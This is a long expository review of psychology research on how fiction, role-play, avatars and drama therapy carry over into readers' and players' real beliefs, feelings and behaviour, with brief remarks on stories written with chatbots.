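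Readers repeat some of the planted errors when they answer questions afterwards. In one recent experiment with 72 undergraduates, readers gave the wrong answer 36.5% of the time if the story had contained it and 4.6% of the time if the story had left the fact out. They had been told to leave a question blank if they didn't know the answer, so they were not just guessing.

Forgetting the source explains only part of this. Marsh and colleagues found that readers could correctly say that an answer had appeared in the story, yet often believed they had also known it beforehand. This included false answers, which they are unlikely to have met elsewhere. A person can therefore remember reading something in a novel and still treat it as knowledge.

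In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio tried three ways of preventing these errors. Warning students that the stories contained mistakes did not help, and neither did giving them stories written for eleven-year-olds, which should have left more attention free for checking. Making readers look for an error in every sentence as they read reduced the effect but did not remove it. Readers repeated about 5% of the errors they had noticed themselves, according to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the experiments. When Fazio and Marsh later slowed the presentation of the stories to give people more time to think, the number of errors rose. Extra time apparently helps readers learn what is on the page, whether or not it is true.

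Readers take fewer false facts from stories that are obviously unreal. Rapp and colleagues put accurate and inaccurate facts into fantasy and science fiction, and readers used the false ones less than when the setting was realistic. An unreliable narrator also reduces the effect somewhat. In an experiment with 72 undergraduates, some stories had a conscientious narrator with an excellent memory and others a forgetful, irresponsible one. Readers repeated 40.6% of the false facts from the reliable narrator and 32.3% from the unreliable one. After subtracting the baseline of 4.6% from both, the unreliable narrator had about 77% of the reliable narrator's influence. A follow-up with a new story, which stressed the narrator's expertise from the first page, gave 53.4% and 39.4%, a similar proportion. Readers told the researchers that they distrusted the unreliable narrator, but most of the influence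 remained.

None of this measures the fictional frame itself, because no group met the same false facts in an encyclopedia or a newspaper.

Learning from a novel is not always a mistake, because much of the background in realistic fiction is true. In a survey by Prentice and Gerrig, students neither agreed nor disagreed that one should assume information in fiction to be false. A fictional label leaves readers to work out which sentences are unreliable. Labels on single statements remove that difficulty and have a much stronger effect. A repeated statement tends to seem truer than a new one, which is known as the illusory truth effect. According to the *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, marking individual statements as false when people first see them reverses this effect on average, so that people later judge those statements less true than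 new ones.

This probably applies to stories that people write with a chatbot, though none of these experiments involved one. If a doctor in such a story says that a certain dose of a drug is safe, the user knows that the doctor is invented but not whether the dose is. A general notice that everything is made up doesn't help her work this out, because it applies to correct and incorrect details alike.

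### Learning afterwards that a story was untrue

Green and Donahue (2011), in *Persistence of belief change in the face of deception*, tested whether readers give up beliefs they took from a story presented as fact when they later learn it was false. In their experiment with 160 participants, one group read a story as fiction and another read it as fact. Two more groups also read it as fact but learned afterwards that it was inaccurate, either through an honest mistake or because the author meant to deceive. A control group read no story.

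The story shifted beliefs in every group that read it, including beliefs about whether neighbours can draw a person into using hard drugs. Readers who learned of the deception thought badly of the author but did not correct their beliefs. When the researchers asked them to circle parts of the story that seemed false, their answers suggested that they were trying and failing to allow for the inaccuracy. Readers who learn that an author lied still don't know which details are wrong or how far those details have already shaped their opinions. However, with only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a partial correction.

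The story did not change broader attitudes, such as sympathy for drug users or support for legalisation, under any of the labels. Readers seem to have adopted only what the plot directly implied.

Beliefs taken from short news items may be easier to correct. In *Debriefing works*, participants in a fake news study rated the truth of fabricated news items again some time after learning of the deception, and their average rating fell from 28.9 to 20.6. At the follow-up they also gave lower ratings to fabrications they had seen before (18.9) than to new ones (22.1), so the earlier exposure had not left them more inclined to believe the fabrications. A reader can reject a fabricated headline entirely, but this is harder with a story, which mixes false events with believable people and places.

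### Beliefs two weeks later

Some researchers suspect that fiction persuades more as time passes. The idea, known as the "sleeper effect", comes from wartime research on propaganda. A message from an untrustworthy source persuades little at first, because people discount it. If they forget the source faster than the message, the message's influence grows. Knowing that a text is fiction could lead readers to discount it in the same way, in which case the fictional frame would limit the text's influence at first but stop doing so within weeks.

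Appel and Richter tested this with 81 people. In their main story, a student is kidnapped in what turns out to be a hoax, and the characters make sixteen factual claims, half of them false. One character might say that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Participants rated their agreement with such claims on a nine-point scale, half of them straight after reading and half two weeks later. A control group read an unrelated story.

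Appel and Richter found that reading false claims lowered agreement with the truth by 0.34 points immediately and by 0.61 points after two weeks. Readers also felt somewhat less certain of their answers than the control group immediately after reading, but about as certain after two weeks. The researchers concluded that readers had by then absorbed the claims into their general knowledge.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. The gap between true and false claims widened significantly, from 0.34 to 0.76 points, but partly because true claims became more persuasive. The increase for false claims alone was 0.27 points, with a 95% interval, calculated from the published standard errors, of about −0.09 to 0.63, which includes zero. The change in certainty over time was also not significant.

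The sleeper-effect explanation also requires readers to discount a story at first because it is fiction, then forget that it was fiction. But in the murder-story experiment, the fiction label reduced the story's influence little or not at all. Appel and Richter acknowledge that they could not be sure their readers had discounted the story because it was fictional. An experiment could settle this by presenting the same story as news to some readers and as fiction to others, then testing both groups immediately and after a delay. If the fiction label matters less as readers forget it, the story's effect on the fiction group should grow between the two tests.

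Later work does not support growth over time as a general rule, though it is not a direct replication. Oschatz and Marker pooled 14 studies that had measured persuasion both immediately and after a delay of one day to six months. The advantage of stories over other messages was 0.14 standard deviations at first and 0.16 later, a difference that chance could easily explain. Within the delayed measurements, the advantage fell by 0.002 per day. Oschatz and Marker call this close to zero, but over two months it would add up to 0.12, most of the advantage. A steady advantage could also mean that both kinds of message fade at the same rate, which the researchers think is likely.

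Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, looked at radio, television and film. The average effect was 0.27 standard deviations in studies that tested people immediately and 0.20 in studies that tested them after a delay. This comparison is loose because the studies used different stories. Where researchers followed the same audience over time, the effect declined in almost every case, but it was sometimes still detectable more than a year later, even though audiences knew the stories were invented.

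### The size of the effect across many experiments

Stories change beliefs by a small to moderate amount on average. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) pooled 37 results from 7,376 people and found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agree with it. This is equivalent to a difference of roughly 0.35 standard deviations between people who were exposed to the story and people who were not. Rahmani and colleagues found a similar effect on beliefs, 0.32, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.55. Dramas made purely to entertain were about as influential as dramas made to teach. Across all outcomes, the effect averaged 0.32 in laboratories but only 0.11 in field settings, where people can more easily stop paying attention.

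The murder story's effect of about one standard deviation is thus unusually large. Its readers answered questions about the exact point of the plot, minutes after finishing it. The story is good for testing labels, because dividing by a large effect gives a more stable ratio, but it is a poor guide to how an ordinary evening of television affects people's opinions.

Much of the persuasion may also have little to do with storytelling. Oschatz and Marker found that stories changed attitudes and intentions more than other messages did, but for beliefs the difference was only 0.02 standard deviations immediately and 0.11 later, neither distinguishable from zero. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* reports an overall correlation of just 0.063 between narratives and persuasion, and no significant effect for printed stories.

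These averages do not measure the effect of labelling a story as fiction, because most of the underlying experiments compare a story with no story or with a brochure. Some of the researchers also sorted their studies by whether the story was fictional, and Braddock and Dillard found mixed results. In Oschatz and Marker's delayed measurements, the advantage over non-story messages was 0.08 for fictional stories and 0.11 for true ones. The difference was statistically significant, but only four of the studies used true stories, and true and fictional stories differ in more than their truth. A documentary about cancer screening, for example, has a different script, length and cast from a soap opera about it.

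## Effects on people who play a role or a game

In the experiments on feelings and beliefs, participants mostly read or watched something that other people had made. A person who plays a role chooses many of the words and actions herself, which could increase their effect on her. Someone who has to argue for a view looks for reasons that she finds convincing, and she knows better than another writer would what those are. She may also draw conclusions about herself from what she does. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people often work out their attitudes by observing their own behaviour, as an outsider would, an idea that became known as self-perception. Ratan, Beyea and colleagues (2019), in *Avatar characteristics induce users’ behavioral conformity with small-to-medium effect sizes*, describe a 1966 experiment in which people looked at photographs of others and then heard that their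 own heart rate had gone up. They then rated the people in the photographs as more attractive, apparently because they took the faster heartbeat as a sign of attraction.

A fictional frame ought to weaken such inferences. A woman who has just played a torturer can attribute her cruel words to the part, so she has no reason to conclude that she is cruel. Almost none of the research on roles and games tests whether people reason this way, because it has no comparison group who believe the interaction is real. It compares players with non-players, or players of one role with players of another, so it can show that effects carry over from the role or game, but not how much the fictional frame reduced them.

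### Arguing for an assigned view

Irving Janis and Bert King published the classic experiment on roles and opinions in 1954. According to *How To Encourage People To Change Their Own Minds*, one participant gave a talk while two others listened, and then a listener gave a talk on a different topic. Joseph's *Effects of Emotional Role-Playing in Modifying Study Habits and Attitude* says the topics were how many cinemas would be open in three years, how much meat would be available that year, and when a cure for the common cold would be found. About a month earlier, everyone had stated their opinions on these topics. On two of them, speakers changed their minds significantly more than listeners. On the third, both changed about equally, though speaking tended to make people more confident in their new opinion.

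The listeners heard the same arguments, so the extra change came from presenting them. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, report that people who improvised a speech changed their views more than people who read a prepared one and concentrated on their delivery. Janis and King thought that improvisers convince themselves by coming up with new arguments. Janis and King did not vary the frame. Every speaker knew the view came from the experimenters, and nobody gave the same talk as a statement of personal belief.

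Some of the change seems to happen before the role-playing begins. In *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, Greenwald (1969) told 50 students that they would write in favour of an arbitrarily assigned side, either general or career-oriented college education. First, the students had to judge ten arguments as valid or invalid. Those who expected to defend the view they already held tended to accept the arguments for it and reject the others. Those who expected to defend the opposite view accepted about as many arguments for one side as for the other.

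Greenwald ended the experiment before any student wrote an essay, but the assignment had already affected their opinions. He measured these on a scale from 0 to 20, with higher scores favouring career-oriented education. Among students who had initially preferred a general education, those preparing to argue against it scored 10.2 and those preparing to defend it scored 6.9. Preparing for a role can apparently make people consider arguments that they would normally dismiss. This isn't always bad, since some of those arguments may be good. Here too, every student knew throughout that the assignment was arbitrary.

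### Having an excuse for what one said

Festinger and Carlsmith instead proposed that people feel an unpleasant tension, called cognitive dissonance, when they have said something they don't believe, and that they can relieve it by coming to believe what they said. A good excuse for having said it should reduce the tension, so their opinions should change less.

In Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, male students spent an hour putting spools on a tray and turning pegs. The experimenter then offered some of them either one dollar or twenty to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable. Later, in what looked like an unrelated interview, the students rated the tasks on a scale from −5 to +5. Those who had told no lie gave an average of −0.45, those who had lied for twenty dollars gave −0.05, and those who had lied for one dollar gave +1.35. The researchers concluded that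 the students paid one dollar, unlike those paid twenty, lacked a sufficient excuse for lying and so changed their opinion to fit what they had said.

Each group had only 20 students, and the researchers had excluded another 11, all from the two paid groups. Some of them had refused the job or told the next participant the truth. Such people may be the least likely to change their opinion, so excluding them could have exaggerated the effect. The experiment also had no fictional frame, since the students told what looked like a real lie to someone who seemed to believe it.

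If dissonance explains why role-players change their minds, a fictional frame should protect them, because "I only said it for the part" gives them an excuse for saying things they don't believe. If they change their minds because they have thought up good arguments, the frame should make less difference, because an actor who improvises a speech has to think up the same arguments as a sincere speaker.

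Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran by far the largest test of the excuse. They recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries and analysed data from 3,822 of them. In most laboratories, two groups spent up to five minutes writing arguments for higher tuition fees, which students generally oppose. The experimenter simply told one group to start, but told the other that the task was completely voluntary. Members of this second group agreed to do it and signed a form. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the university to look into.

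Students who wrote in favour of higher fees ended up less opposed to them than students who wrote about something else, by 0.26 standard deviations (95% interval 0.18 to 0.34). Having a choice about writing the essay made little or no difference (−0.03, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.04). Among students who had also stated their attitude weeks earlier, those who chose to write the essay moved towards higher fees by 1.00 point on a nine-point scale, those who were told to write it moved by 0.97, and those who wrote about something else moved by 0.47. The average essay writer still firmly opposed the increase.

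By the retained-effect formula, with the third group as the control, writing on instruction kept (0.97 − 0.47)/(1.00 − 0.47), or about 94%, of the effect of writing freely. The 95% interval by Fieller's method runs from 68% to 129%, so the excuse "they told me to write it" removed at most about a third of the effect and quite possibly none.

Essay writers felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the third group, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those who wrote freely, the students who felt most conflicted were the least favourable to higher fees afterwards, which makes it less likely that discomfort drove the change. The simpler explanation is that students persuaded themselves, though Vaidis and colleagues point out that their experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

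Defenders of the older research object that the instructed students may not have had much of an excuse. They rated their freedom to decline at 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 9, near the middle, compared with 6.5 among those who wrote freely. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that nine earlier studies had even higher ratings in their low-choice groups and still reported results supporting dissonance theory. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that essay writers who felt freer had changed more. Sleegers and colleagues note that students who strongly oppose higher fees may both feel pushed into writing and refuse to change their minds, which could also explain this result.

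The experiment also didn't test fiction. The students believed that a real university committee would read their arguments and use them in its decision, whereas someone who writes the same arguments for a character in a play has a better excuse and affects no real decision. The result still makes it doubtful that an excuse alone protects people from the effects of writing persuasive arguments. That doubt extends to a user who writes a recruiting speech for an extremist in a chatbot story, since she has to come up with persuasive arguments even if she finds the character repulsive.

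### Behaving like one's avatar

In video games and virtual reality, players act through an avatar, a figure that represents them. People tend to behave in line with their avatar's characteristics, which is called the Proteus effect. *Five canonical findings from 30 years of psychological experimentation in virtual reality* (Bailenson, DeVeaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the first experiments, people with taller avatars negotiated more confidently than people with shorter ones. In another experiment, participants wrote more aggressive stories when their avatar wore Ku Klux Klan robes than when it was dressed as a doctor.

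Ratan and colleagues pooled 46 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned avatars to a total of 3,867 participants. The average correlation between the avatar's characteristics and the user's behaviour or attitudes was 0.24 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.27), equivalent to a difference of about half a standard deviation between people with contrasting avatars. The correlation was similar for behaviour (0.23) and attitudes (0.26).

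The true figure is probably lower. Small experiments reported much larger effects than big ones, which often happens when small studies with disappointing results remain unpublished. One experiment with 12 people had a correlation of 0.76, and one with 120 had 0.02. A standard correction for missing studies lowered the average to 0.18, or a little over a third of a standard deviation. However, some of the small studies used more elaborate equipment, which may have made their effects larger.

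In two experiments in the collection, people who controlled an avatar conformed to it more than people who only watched it. In one, published by Gunwoo Yoon and Patrick Vargas in 2014, participants played a short game as a hero or a villain and then decided how much chocolate or chilli sauce a stranger would have to eat. Those who had played the villain served more chilli, so the role influenced what they did to someone they believed was real.

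Feeling close to the avatar may strengthen the effect. In *Investigating the Impact of Customized Avatars and the Proteus Effect*, Kocur, Kloss and colleagues (2025) had people hold weights in virtual reality, and an athletic avatar lowered their heart rate only if they had customised it. Bailenson and colleagues cite a second meta-analysis that found a stronger effect in immersive virtual reality than on flat screens. Both results fit Walton's view that a person's position inside a fiction matters. Ratan and colleagues also suspect that closeness strengthens the effect, but their data support this only weakly. The nine studies they rely on mostly tested such factors and had an average correlation of 0.22, slightly below the overall figure.

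These experiments varied the avatar, not the frame. All the participants knew that the body on the screen was artificial, and it would be very hard to convince a control group that their own bodies had changed. The Proteus effect therefore shows that an avatar can influence people who know it is not their real body. It is unknown how much stronger the influence would be if they believed the body was theirs. It is also unclear how long the effect lasts, because only five of the 46 experiments measured behaviour after people had stopped using the avatar.

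### Children who worked as Batman

Pretending can also change behaviour for the better. In *The "Batman Effect"* (2017), Rachel White, Emily Prager and colleagues asked 180 children, aged four and six, to work on a dull computer task for ten minutes. The children could take a break at any time to play a much more attractive game on a tablet. One group had to ask themselves, "Am I working hard?" A second group used their own names in the question. Children in the third group chose a hard-working character such as Batman or Dora the Explorer, put on a piece of costume and asked, for example, "Is Batman working hard?"

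The children who pretended to be a character spent the most time on the task, followed by those who referred to themselves by name. White and colleagues suggest that seeing oneself from the outside makes temptation easier to resist, and that pretending to be someone else increases the distance from oneself. If so, the fictional frame may help produce the effect, because a child pretending to be Batman can set aside her own boredom.

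The experiment compared pretending with not pretending, so it does not give a retained effect. It also combined several things that might have helped, including the costume, the fun of dressing up and an admired example of hard work. A group pretending to be a lazy character would show whether the distance or the character matters. The researchers measured perseverance while the children were still pretending, so the result is not evidence that the effect lasts after the pretending stops.

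### Giving shocks to a virtual woman

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, volunteers believed they were giving a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The stranger was an actor and received no shocks. Mel Slater, Angus Antley and colleagues repeated the set-up in virtual reality in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* (2006). They replaced the actor with a computer-generated woman, and all 34 participants knew she was not real.

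Twenty-three participants could see and hear the woman, who complained as the shocks grew stronger and demanded that the experiment stop. The other 11 communicated with her only by text after a brief introduction, and all of them gave the full 20 shocks. Of those who could see and hear her, 17 gave all 20 shocks and 6 stopped early, one of them after 9 shocks. Many of the others said afterwards that they had thought about stopping. This group also showed more bodily signs of stress than the text group.

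Slater and colleagues found that participants who experienced the woman more vividly were more distressed, even though everyone knew she was not real. The data do not fully support their conclusion that people tended to respond as if the situation were real, because they did not vary the frame: no group believed that she was a real person. Including such a group would have been unethical, which was why they used virtual reality.

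Milgram's own results cannot fill this gap, because continuing means something different in the two experiments. A volunteer who thinks the victim is real has a strong moral reason to stop, whereas one who knows that she is a computer graphic has a good reason to carry on. The similar proportions who continued to the end, 26 of 40 in Milgram's best-known version and 17 of 23 in the virtual one, could therefore reflect very different states of mind. The six who stopped in the virtual experiment are more informative, because they gave up a harmless task even though there was no real victim to protect.

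Bailenson and colleagues describe a well-known virtual reality demonstration in which people walk along a plank over a virtual chasm. Participants show real fear and move as if they could fall, although they know they are standing on a laboratory floor. As Walton would expect of make-believe, they react physically to what they seem to face. But like the work discussed above, the demonstration does not compare these reactions with those of people on a real plank at the same height.

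### Violent video games

Researchers have argued for decades about whether violent games make players more aggressive in real life. The two sides now disagree more about how to interpret the numbers than about the numbers themselves.

Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull (2018) pooled 24 studies that followed more than 17,000 young people for three months to four years. They tested whether those who played violent games more became more physically aggressive than others who were equally aggressive at the start. The standardised coefficient was 0.106 (95% interval 0.078 to 0.134), and it fell to 0.078 (0.053 to 0.102) when they also adjusted for all the other background factors the studies recorded. On the lower estimate, a teenager one standard deviation above average in violent play would later be about 0.08 standard deviations more aggressive than an otherwise similar teenager with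 average play.

Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein (2019) found no such association among 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15. Their study was a registered report, so the journal reviewed their plan before they had any results, and they could not choose an analysis to suit those results. They also took the violence of each game from official age ratings instead of asking the players, and asked a parent or carer about the teenager's aggression. These are improvements, but the study covered only a single point in time and was small for the effects in dispute. With about a thousand people, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.06 to be statistically significant. The study would detect a true correlation of 0.08 about 70% of the time and one of 0.06 slightly less than half the time. The result therefore counts against a moderate association but can't exclude a very small one.

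Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Christopher Ferguson (2020), who are critics of the long-term research, then pooled it again. They included 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found an average correlation of 0.059. Better-designed studies tended to report smaller effects, and in those that followed the most good practices the correlation was 0.012, indistinguishable from zero. Effects were also smaller over longer periods, although they should grow if the influence of gaming builds up.

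| Analysis of long-term studies | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prescott and colleagues, adjusted for earlier aggression | 0.106 | 0.078 to 0.134 |
| Prescott and colleagues, adjusted for all recorded factors | 0.078 | 0.053 to 0.102 |
| Drummond and colleagues, all samples | 0.059 | |
| Drummond and colleagues, studies with the most good practices | 0.012 | −0.010 to 0.034 |

The last row depends on what the critics counted as good practice, and they described that analysis as exploratory. Even the highest estimate in the table corresponds to about 1% of the variation in aggression. Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele reanalysed several of the competing meta-analyses in 2019 and concluded that their results largely agree, with effects mostly above zero and almost always small. None of the long-term studies assigned games at random, so unrecorded differences between families may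 account for part of this small association.

Laboratory experiments assign games at random, but they measure aggression minutes later and often artificially, such as by how loud a noise the player sends to an opponent. Ratan and colleagues list earlier meta-analyses, many of which mix experiments with surveys, that found correlations between media use and aggression of 0.06 to 0.19. Joseph Hilgard, Christopher Engelhardt and Jeffrey Rouder (2017) corrected the experimental results in one of the most influential of these meta-analyses for missing studies, and the effect on aggressive behaviour became very small.

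This research concerns carry-over from games that players know to be games. The carry-over would be small if the fictional frame worked well, but also if pressing buttons had little influence under any description. Separating these explanations would require some players to believe that the figures they shot were real people. An older experiment on film comes closer to this test. In 1972, Seymour Feshbach showed children footage of a riot and told some that it was news and others that it came from a Hollywood film. Compared with children who had seen no film, those who thought it was news behaved more aggressively afterwards and those who thought it was fiction behaved less aggressively, which would make the retained effect negative. Feshbach varied the frame itself, but this is a single small experiment with young viewers, so it is weak evidence about players.

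### Feelings that cross between player and character

Players in live-action role-playing games, or larps, act out their characters in person, sometimes for a whole weekend. They call it "bleed" when feelings cross between player and character. A recently divorced player may find her character reacting to a betrayal more bitterly than she had planned. Her character's feelings may also stay with her after the game, leaving her angry at, or in love with, the man whose character betrayed hers.

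Larp players also speak of "alibi", the shared understanding that a character's acts don't count as the player's own. It allows people to shout, beg or flirt in ways they would normally avoid. Alibi is closely linked to bleed because the permission to behave differently creates experiences that may be hard to shake off later. A fictional frame could therefore weaken the impact of each act but also lead people to do more extreme things than they otherwise would.

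The evidence for bleed consists mostly of interviews, players' essays and game designers' observations. *The Positive Negative Experience in Extreme Role-Playing* (2010) draws on Markus Montola's interviews with people who had played two short games designed to be deeply unpleasant. Players described strong distress, and many still valued the experience. Such accounts make it credible that bleed happens and show what it is like, but they can't show how common it is, because people who choose extreme games and agree to talk about them are not typical players, and people who know the term "bleed" may be quicker to notice it.

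It is also hard to tell what causes the feelings. After two days of little sleep and constant conflict, players might be upset with each other whatever they had been pretending. A man who takes an insult personally may be right to do so if the other player used her character to say what she really thinks. Interviews cannot separate these causes, and they don't vary the frame. An experiment could vary it using a milder scene, such as a quarrel over money. Some pairs would argue as characters and others as themselves. A few days later, the researchers would ask everyone, including a control group, how they felt about their partner.

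## How drama therapy uses fiction to produce real change

Players of live-action games often discover by accident that a character's feelings can stay with them after the game ends. Drama therapy depends on a similar carryover from fiction to real life. A client who stands up to an invented tyrant in a session should later find it easier to stand up to her brother.

Drama therapy and psychodrama are two professions that use acted scenes to help clients change. Drama therapists guide clients through scripted or improvised scenes, often with invented characters. In psychodrama, which the psychiatrist Jacob Moreno devised, a client acts out an event from her own life as if it were happening now, and other group members play the people in it. *Investigating the role of drama-based strategies in addressing psychological trauma* (Oliver, Grummitt and colleagues, 2026) describes psychodrama as the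 more formally structured of the two.

### One session

In an invented example, a group of eight adults meets every week. One of them, Ruth, grew up with a violent father and has never managed to talk about him for more than a minute. The session starts with a warm-up in which people walk around the room, pass an imaginary ball that keeps getting heavier, and show their mood with a gesture. This gets them used to pretending before anything painful comes up, and it lets the therapist see who is shaky that day.

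The therapist then tells a folk tale about an ogre and his household, and everyone picks a part. Ruth chooses the servant who carries the ogre's keys. She gives the servant her own habit of listening for footsteps, so that she and the others can look at the habit and change it. Putting part of oneself into a character in this way is called dramatic projection, a term associated with the British drama therapist Phil Jones. People can also project onto a puppet or an object. Nobody has to say that the ogre stands for Ruth's father, and Ruth may not have noticed the connection herself.

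In the enactment, the ogre demands his keys and the servant hands them over. The therapist stops the scene and asks for a different ending. She may have Ruth play the ogre instead, which is called role reversal, or ask another member to stand behind the servant and say what the servant doesn't dare say. On the third attempt, the servant keeps the keys.

The group then leaves the roles, which therapists call de-roling. Ruth takes off the servant's apron, puts the keys on a chair, says her own name and mentions what she is cooking that evening. De-roling is meant to stop the servant's fear and the group's anger at the ogre from carrying over as bleed, and the man who played the ogre may need it most.

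Finally, everyone sits down to reflect. Ruth might say that the servant reminded her of herself at nine, or only that keeping the keys felt good. She decides what to take from the story, and the therapist checks whether anyone is too upset to go home. De-roling and reflection therefore have opposing aims, since de-roling should end the servant's fear and reflection should preserve her courage.

### Aesthetic distance

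In the early 1980s, the American drama therapist Robert Landy gave an influential account of why fiction might help. Someone can be so close to a feeling that it overwhelms her, or so far from it that she describes a beating without emotion. Aesthetic distance is the balance between the two, where she has the feeling and can still think about it. *The experience of acting*, which draws on Landy and Moreno, describes aesthetic distance as being present in a drama in two opposing ways at once.

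Therapists can increase or reduce the distance. A mask or a story set long ago increases it for Ruth, while speaking in the first person or using her father's own phrases reduces it. A client who feels nothing may need less distance.

Therapists claim that fiction lowers the threat enough for a person to approach painful material. On this view, the frame is meant to keep Ruth in contact with what frightens her for long enough to change how she responds to it. Suppose talking about her father raises her distress to 8 out of 10 and she stops after a minute, while playing the servant raises it to 5 and she continues for twenty minutes. The retained effect would be below 1 for her distress during the scene, but because she spent twenty times as long with the material, it could be well above 1 for how much she has changed a month later.

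There is little direct evidence that fiction lowers the threat this much. In the experiments on fictional reappraisal, a fictional label typically reduced the reported feeling by less than a quarter, which seems too little to explain an increase from one minute to twenty. But the ogre's hall differs from Ruth's childhood in more than its label, because it has other people in it and an ending she can change. Oliver and colleagues found that programmes often described fiction or aesthetic distance as a way to keep traumatic material manageable, but none of the 26 studies in their review tested a mechanism. Many of the studies described their sessions so briefly that the reviewers could not tell which practices had helped, so the value of de-roling is also unproven.

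### Whether clients get better

Orkibi, Keisari and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Drama-Based Therapies on Mental Health Outcomes*, pooled 30 controlled studies of drama therapy and psychodrama with 1,567 participants. The average benefit was 0.50 standard deviations (interval 0.36 to 0.64), which they describe as similar to that of other psychotherapies. This means the average client ended up better off than about 69% of the comparison group. However, Wang, Ding and Luo (2024), in *Effectiveness of psychodrama on mental health outcomes based on Chinese samples*, report that only 18 of the 30 studies were randomised trials, so the groups in the other 12 may have differed from the start.

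Orkibi and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of psychodrama and drama therapy. Since drama therapists rely more on invented stories and psychodramatists more on the client's own past, this weakly suggests that invented content is not the main source of the benefit. But the comparison is between separate studies with different clients, and psychodrama is also make-believe. When Ruth stages her childhood kitchen, everyone knows that the man shouting at her is another member of the group.

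Wang and colleagues pooled seven Chinese studies of psychodrama with 332 participants and found a larger benefit, 0.77 standard deviations (95% interval 0.59 to 0.95). The comparison groups received health education in five studies and nothing in two. In four studies, both groups also took antidepressants. The reviewers rated four studies at low risk of bias, two as raising some concerns and one at high risk. These ratings look generous. The reviewers had meant to include only randomised trials, yet one study assigned patients by order of admission to hospital and another did not explain how it assigned them. Most studies also relied on self-ratings from participants, who would have known whether they received psychodrama. Only two studies followed participants up, both at six months.

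The evidence is weakest for trauma, where the argument about distance matters most. *Effectiveness of Drama-Based Intervention in Improving Mental Health and Well-Being* reports a benefit of 0.70 standard deviations for trauma-related disorders, but three of the four studies behind that figure only compared people before and after treatment, and people who seek help when they feel worst often improve without it.

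Oliver and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. Only three of their 26 studies were randomised trials, and 19 took no measurements after the programme ended. All three studies that compared groups on post-traumatic stress reported fewer symptoms after drama. Four of the five studies that compared groups on anxiety found no clear advantage for drama, and neither of the two on depression found a robust advantage.

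Drama groups offer company, movement and a therapist's attention as well as fiction, so comparing them with another active treatment is more informative than comparing them with a waiting list. In a trial with 348 Nigerian children who had lived through flooding, drama therapy and music therapy did not differ significantly in their effect on anxiety. In a smaller study of 46 depressed adults taking antidepressants, those who also did psychodrama ended up no less depressed than those who received health education, though a study of that size could have missed a moderate benefit. Among women who had experienced domestic abuse, individual drama therapy reduced general distress more than sessions with a key worker did, but only 15 women took part.

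*Role-playing interventions in adult psychotherapy* (Mazzucato, Savastano and Iudici, 2026) reports one experiment in which role reversal reduced social anxiety more than standard role-playing did. Both groups were pretending, so the experiment doesn't show what the pretending contributed.

### Arguing with a digital voice

Better trials exist for AVATAR therapy, which Julian Leff invented in 2008 for people with psychosis who hear voices that insult or threaten them. The patient uses a computer to design an avatar, with a face and a voice, to resemble the voice that troubles him most, and then talks to it. The therapist sits in another room and speaks the avatar's lines through software that alters her voice. She can also coach him in her own voice, and a video link shows her how he is coping.

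Craig, Rus-Calafell and colleagues (2018), in *AVATAR therapy for auditory verbal hallucinations in people with psychosis*, offered six weekly 50-minute sessions, each including 10 to 15 minutes of conversation with the avatar. In the early sessions, the avatar repeated the voice's usual insults word for word while the therapist encouraged the patient to answer back. Later, the avatar backed down and acknowledged the patient's good qualities. Patients took home recordings to play when they heard the voice.

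This performance is designed to feel real. In *The Role of Sense of Voice Presence and Anxiety Reduction*, Rus-Calafell, Ward and colleagues (2020) asked 39 people who had completed the therapy how closely the avatar resembled their usual experience, and how often they had thought they were actually hearing the voice. Their ratings of its presence were moderate to high throughout. Neither a realistic avatar nor falling anxiety predicted improvement by itself, but the two together were associated with larger drops in how often people heard voices and how severe the voices were overall, though not with a drop in distress. This fits the therapists' claim that the material must be real enough to cause fear and safe enough for the fear to subside. However, the sample was small and excluded everyone who had dropped out.

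Craig and colleagues randomly assigned 150 people to AVATAR therapy or supportive counselling. On a 0-to-44 severity scale, the AVATAR group's average fell from 29.6 to 22.8 after 12 weeks, and the counselling group's fell from 30.5 to 27.5. The adjusted difference was 3.8 points (95% interval 0.9 to 6.7). By 24 weeks it had shrunk to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. The AVATAR group had kept its improvement, with an average of 22.2, but the counselling group had improved further, to 25.2.

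The published effect size of 0.8 at 12 weeks overstates the benefit. It matches the difference between the groups divided by the spread of scores at the start, which was narrow because everyone had severe symptoms. Dividing the same difference by the wider spread at 12 weeks gives about 0.4. Some of the benefit may also have come from the therapists' experience rather than the avatar, because experienced clinicians delivered the AVATAR therapy while graduate assistant psychologists did the counselling.

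*Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis* (Garety, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial at four British sites. The researchers assigned 116 people to a brief form of six sessions, 114 to an extended form of twelve sessions that connected the voice to the person's life history, and 115 to usual care alone. The main outcome was distress. At 16 weeks, it had fallen more in both therapy groups than under usual care, by 0.38 standard deviations for the brief form and 0.58 for the extended form. Neither difference was statistically significant at 28 weeks.

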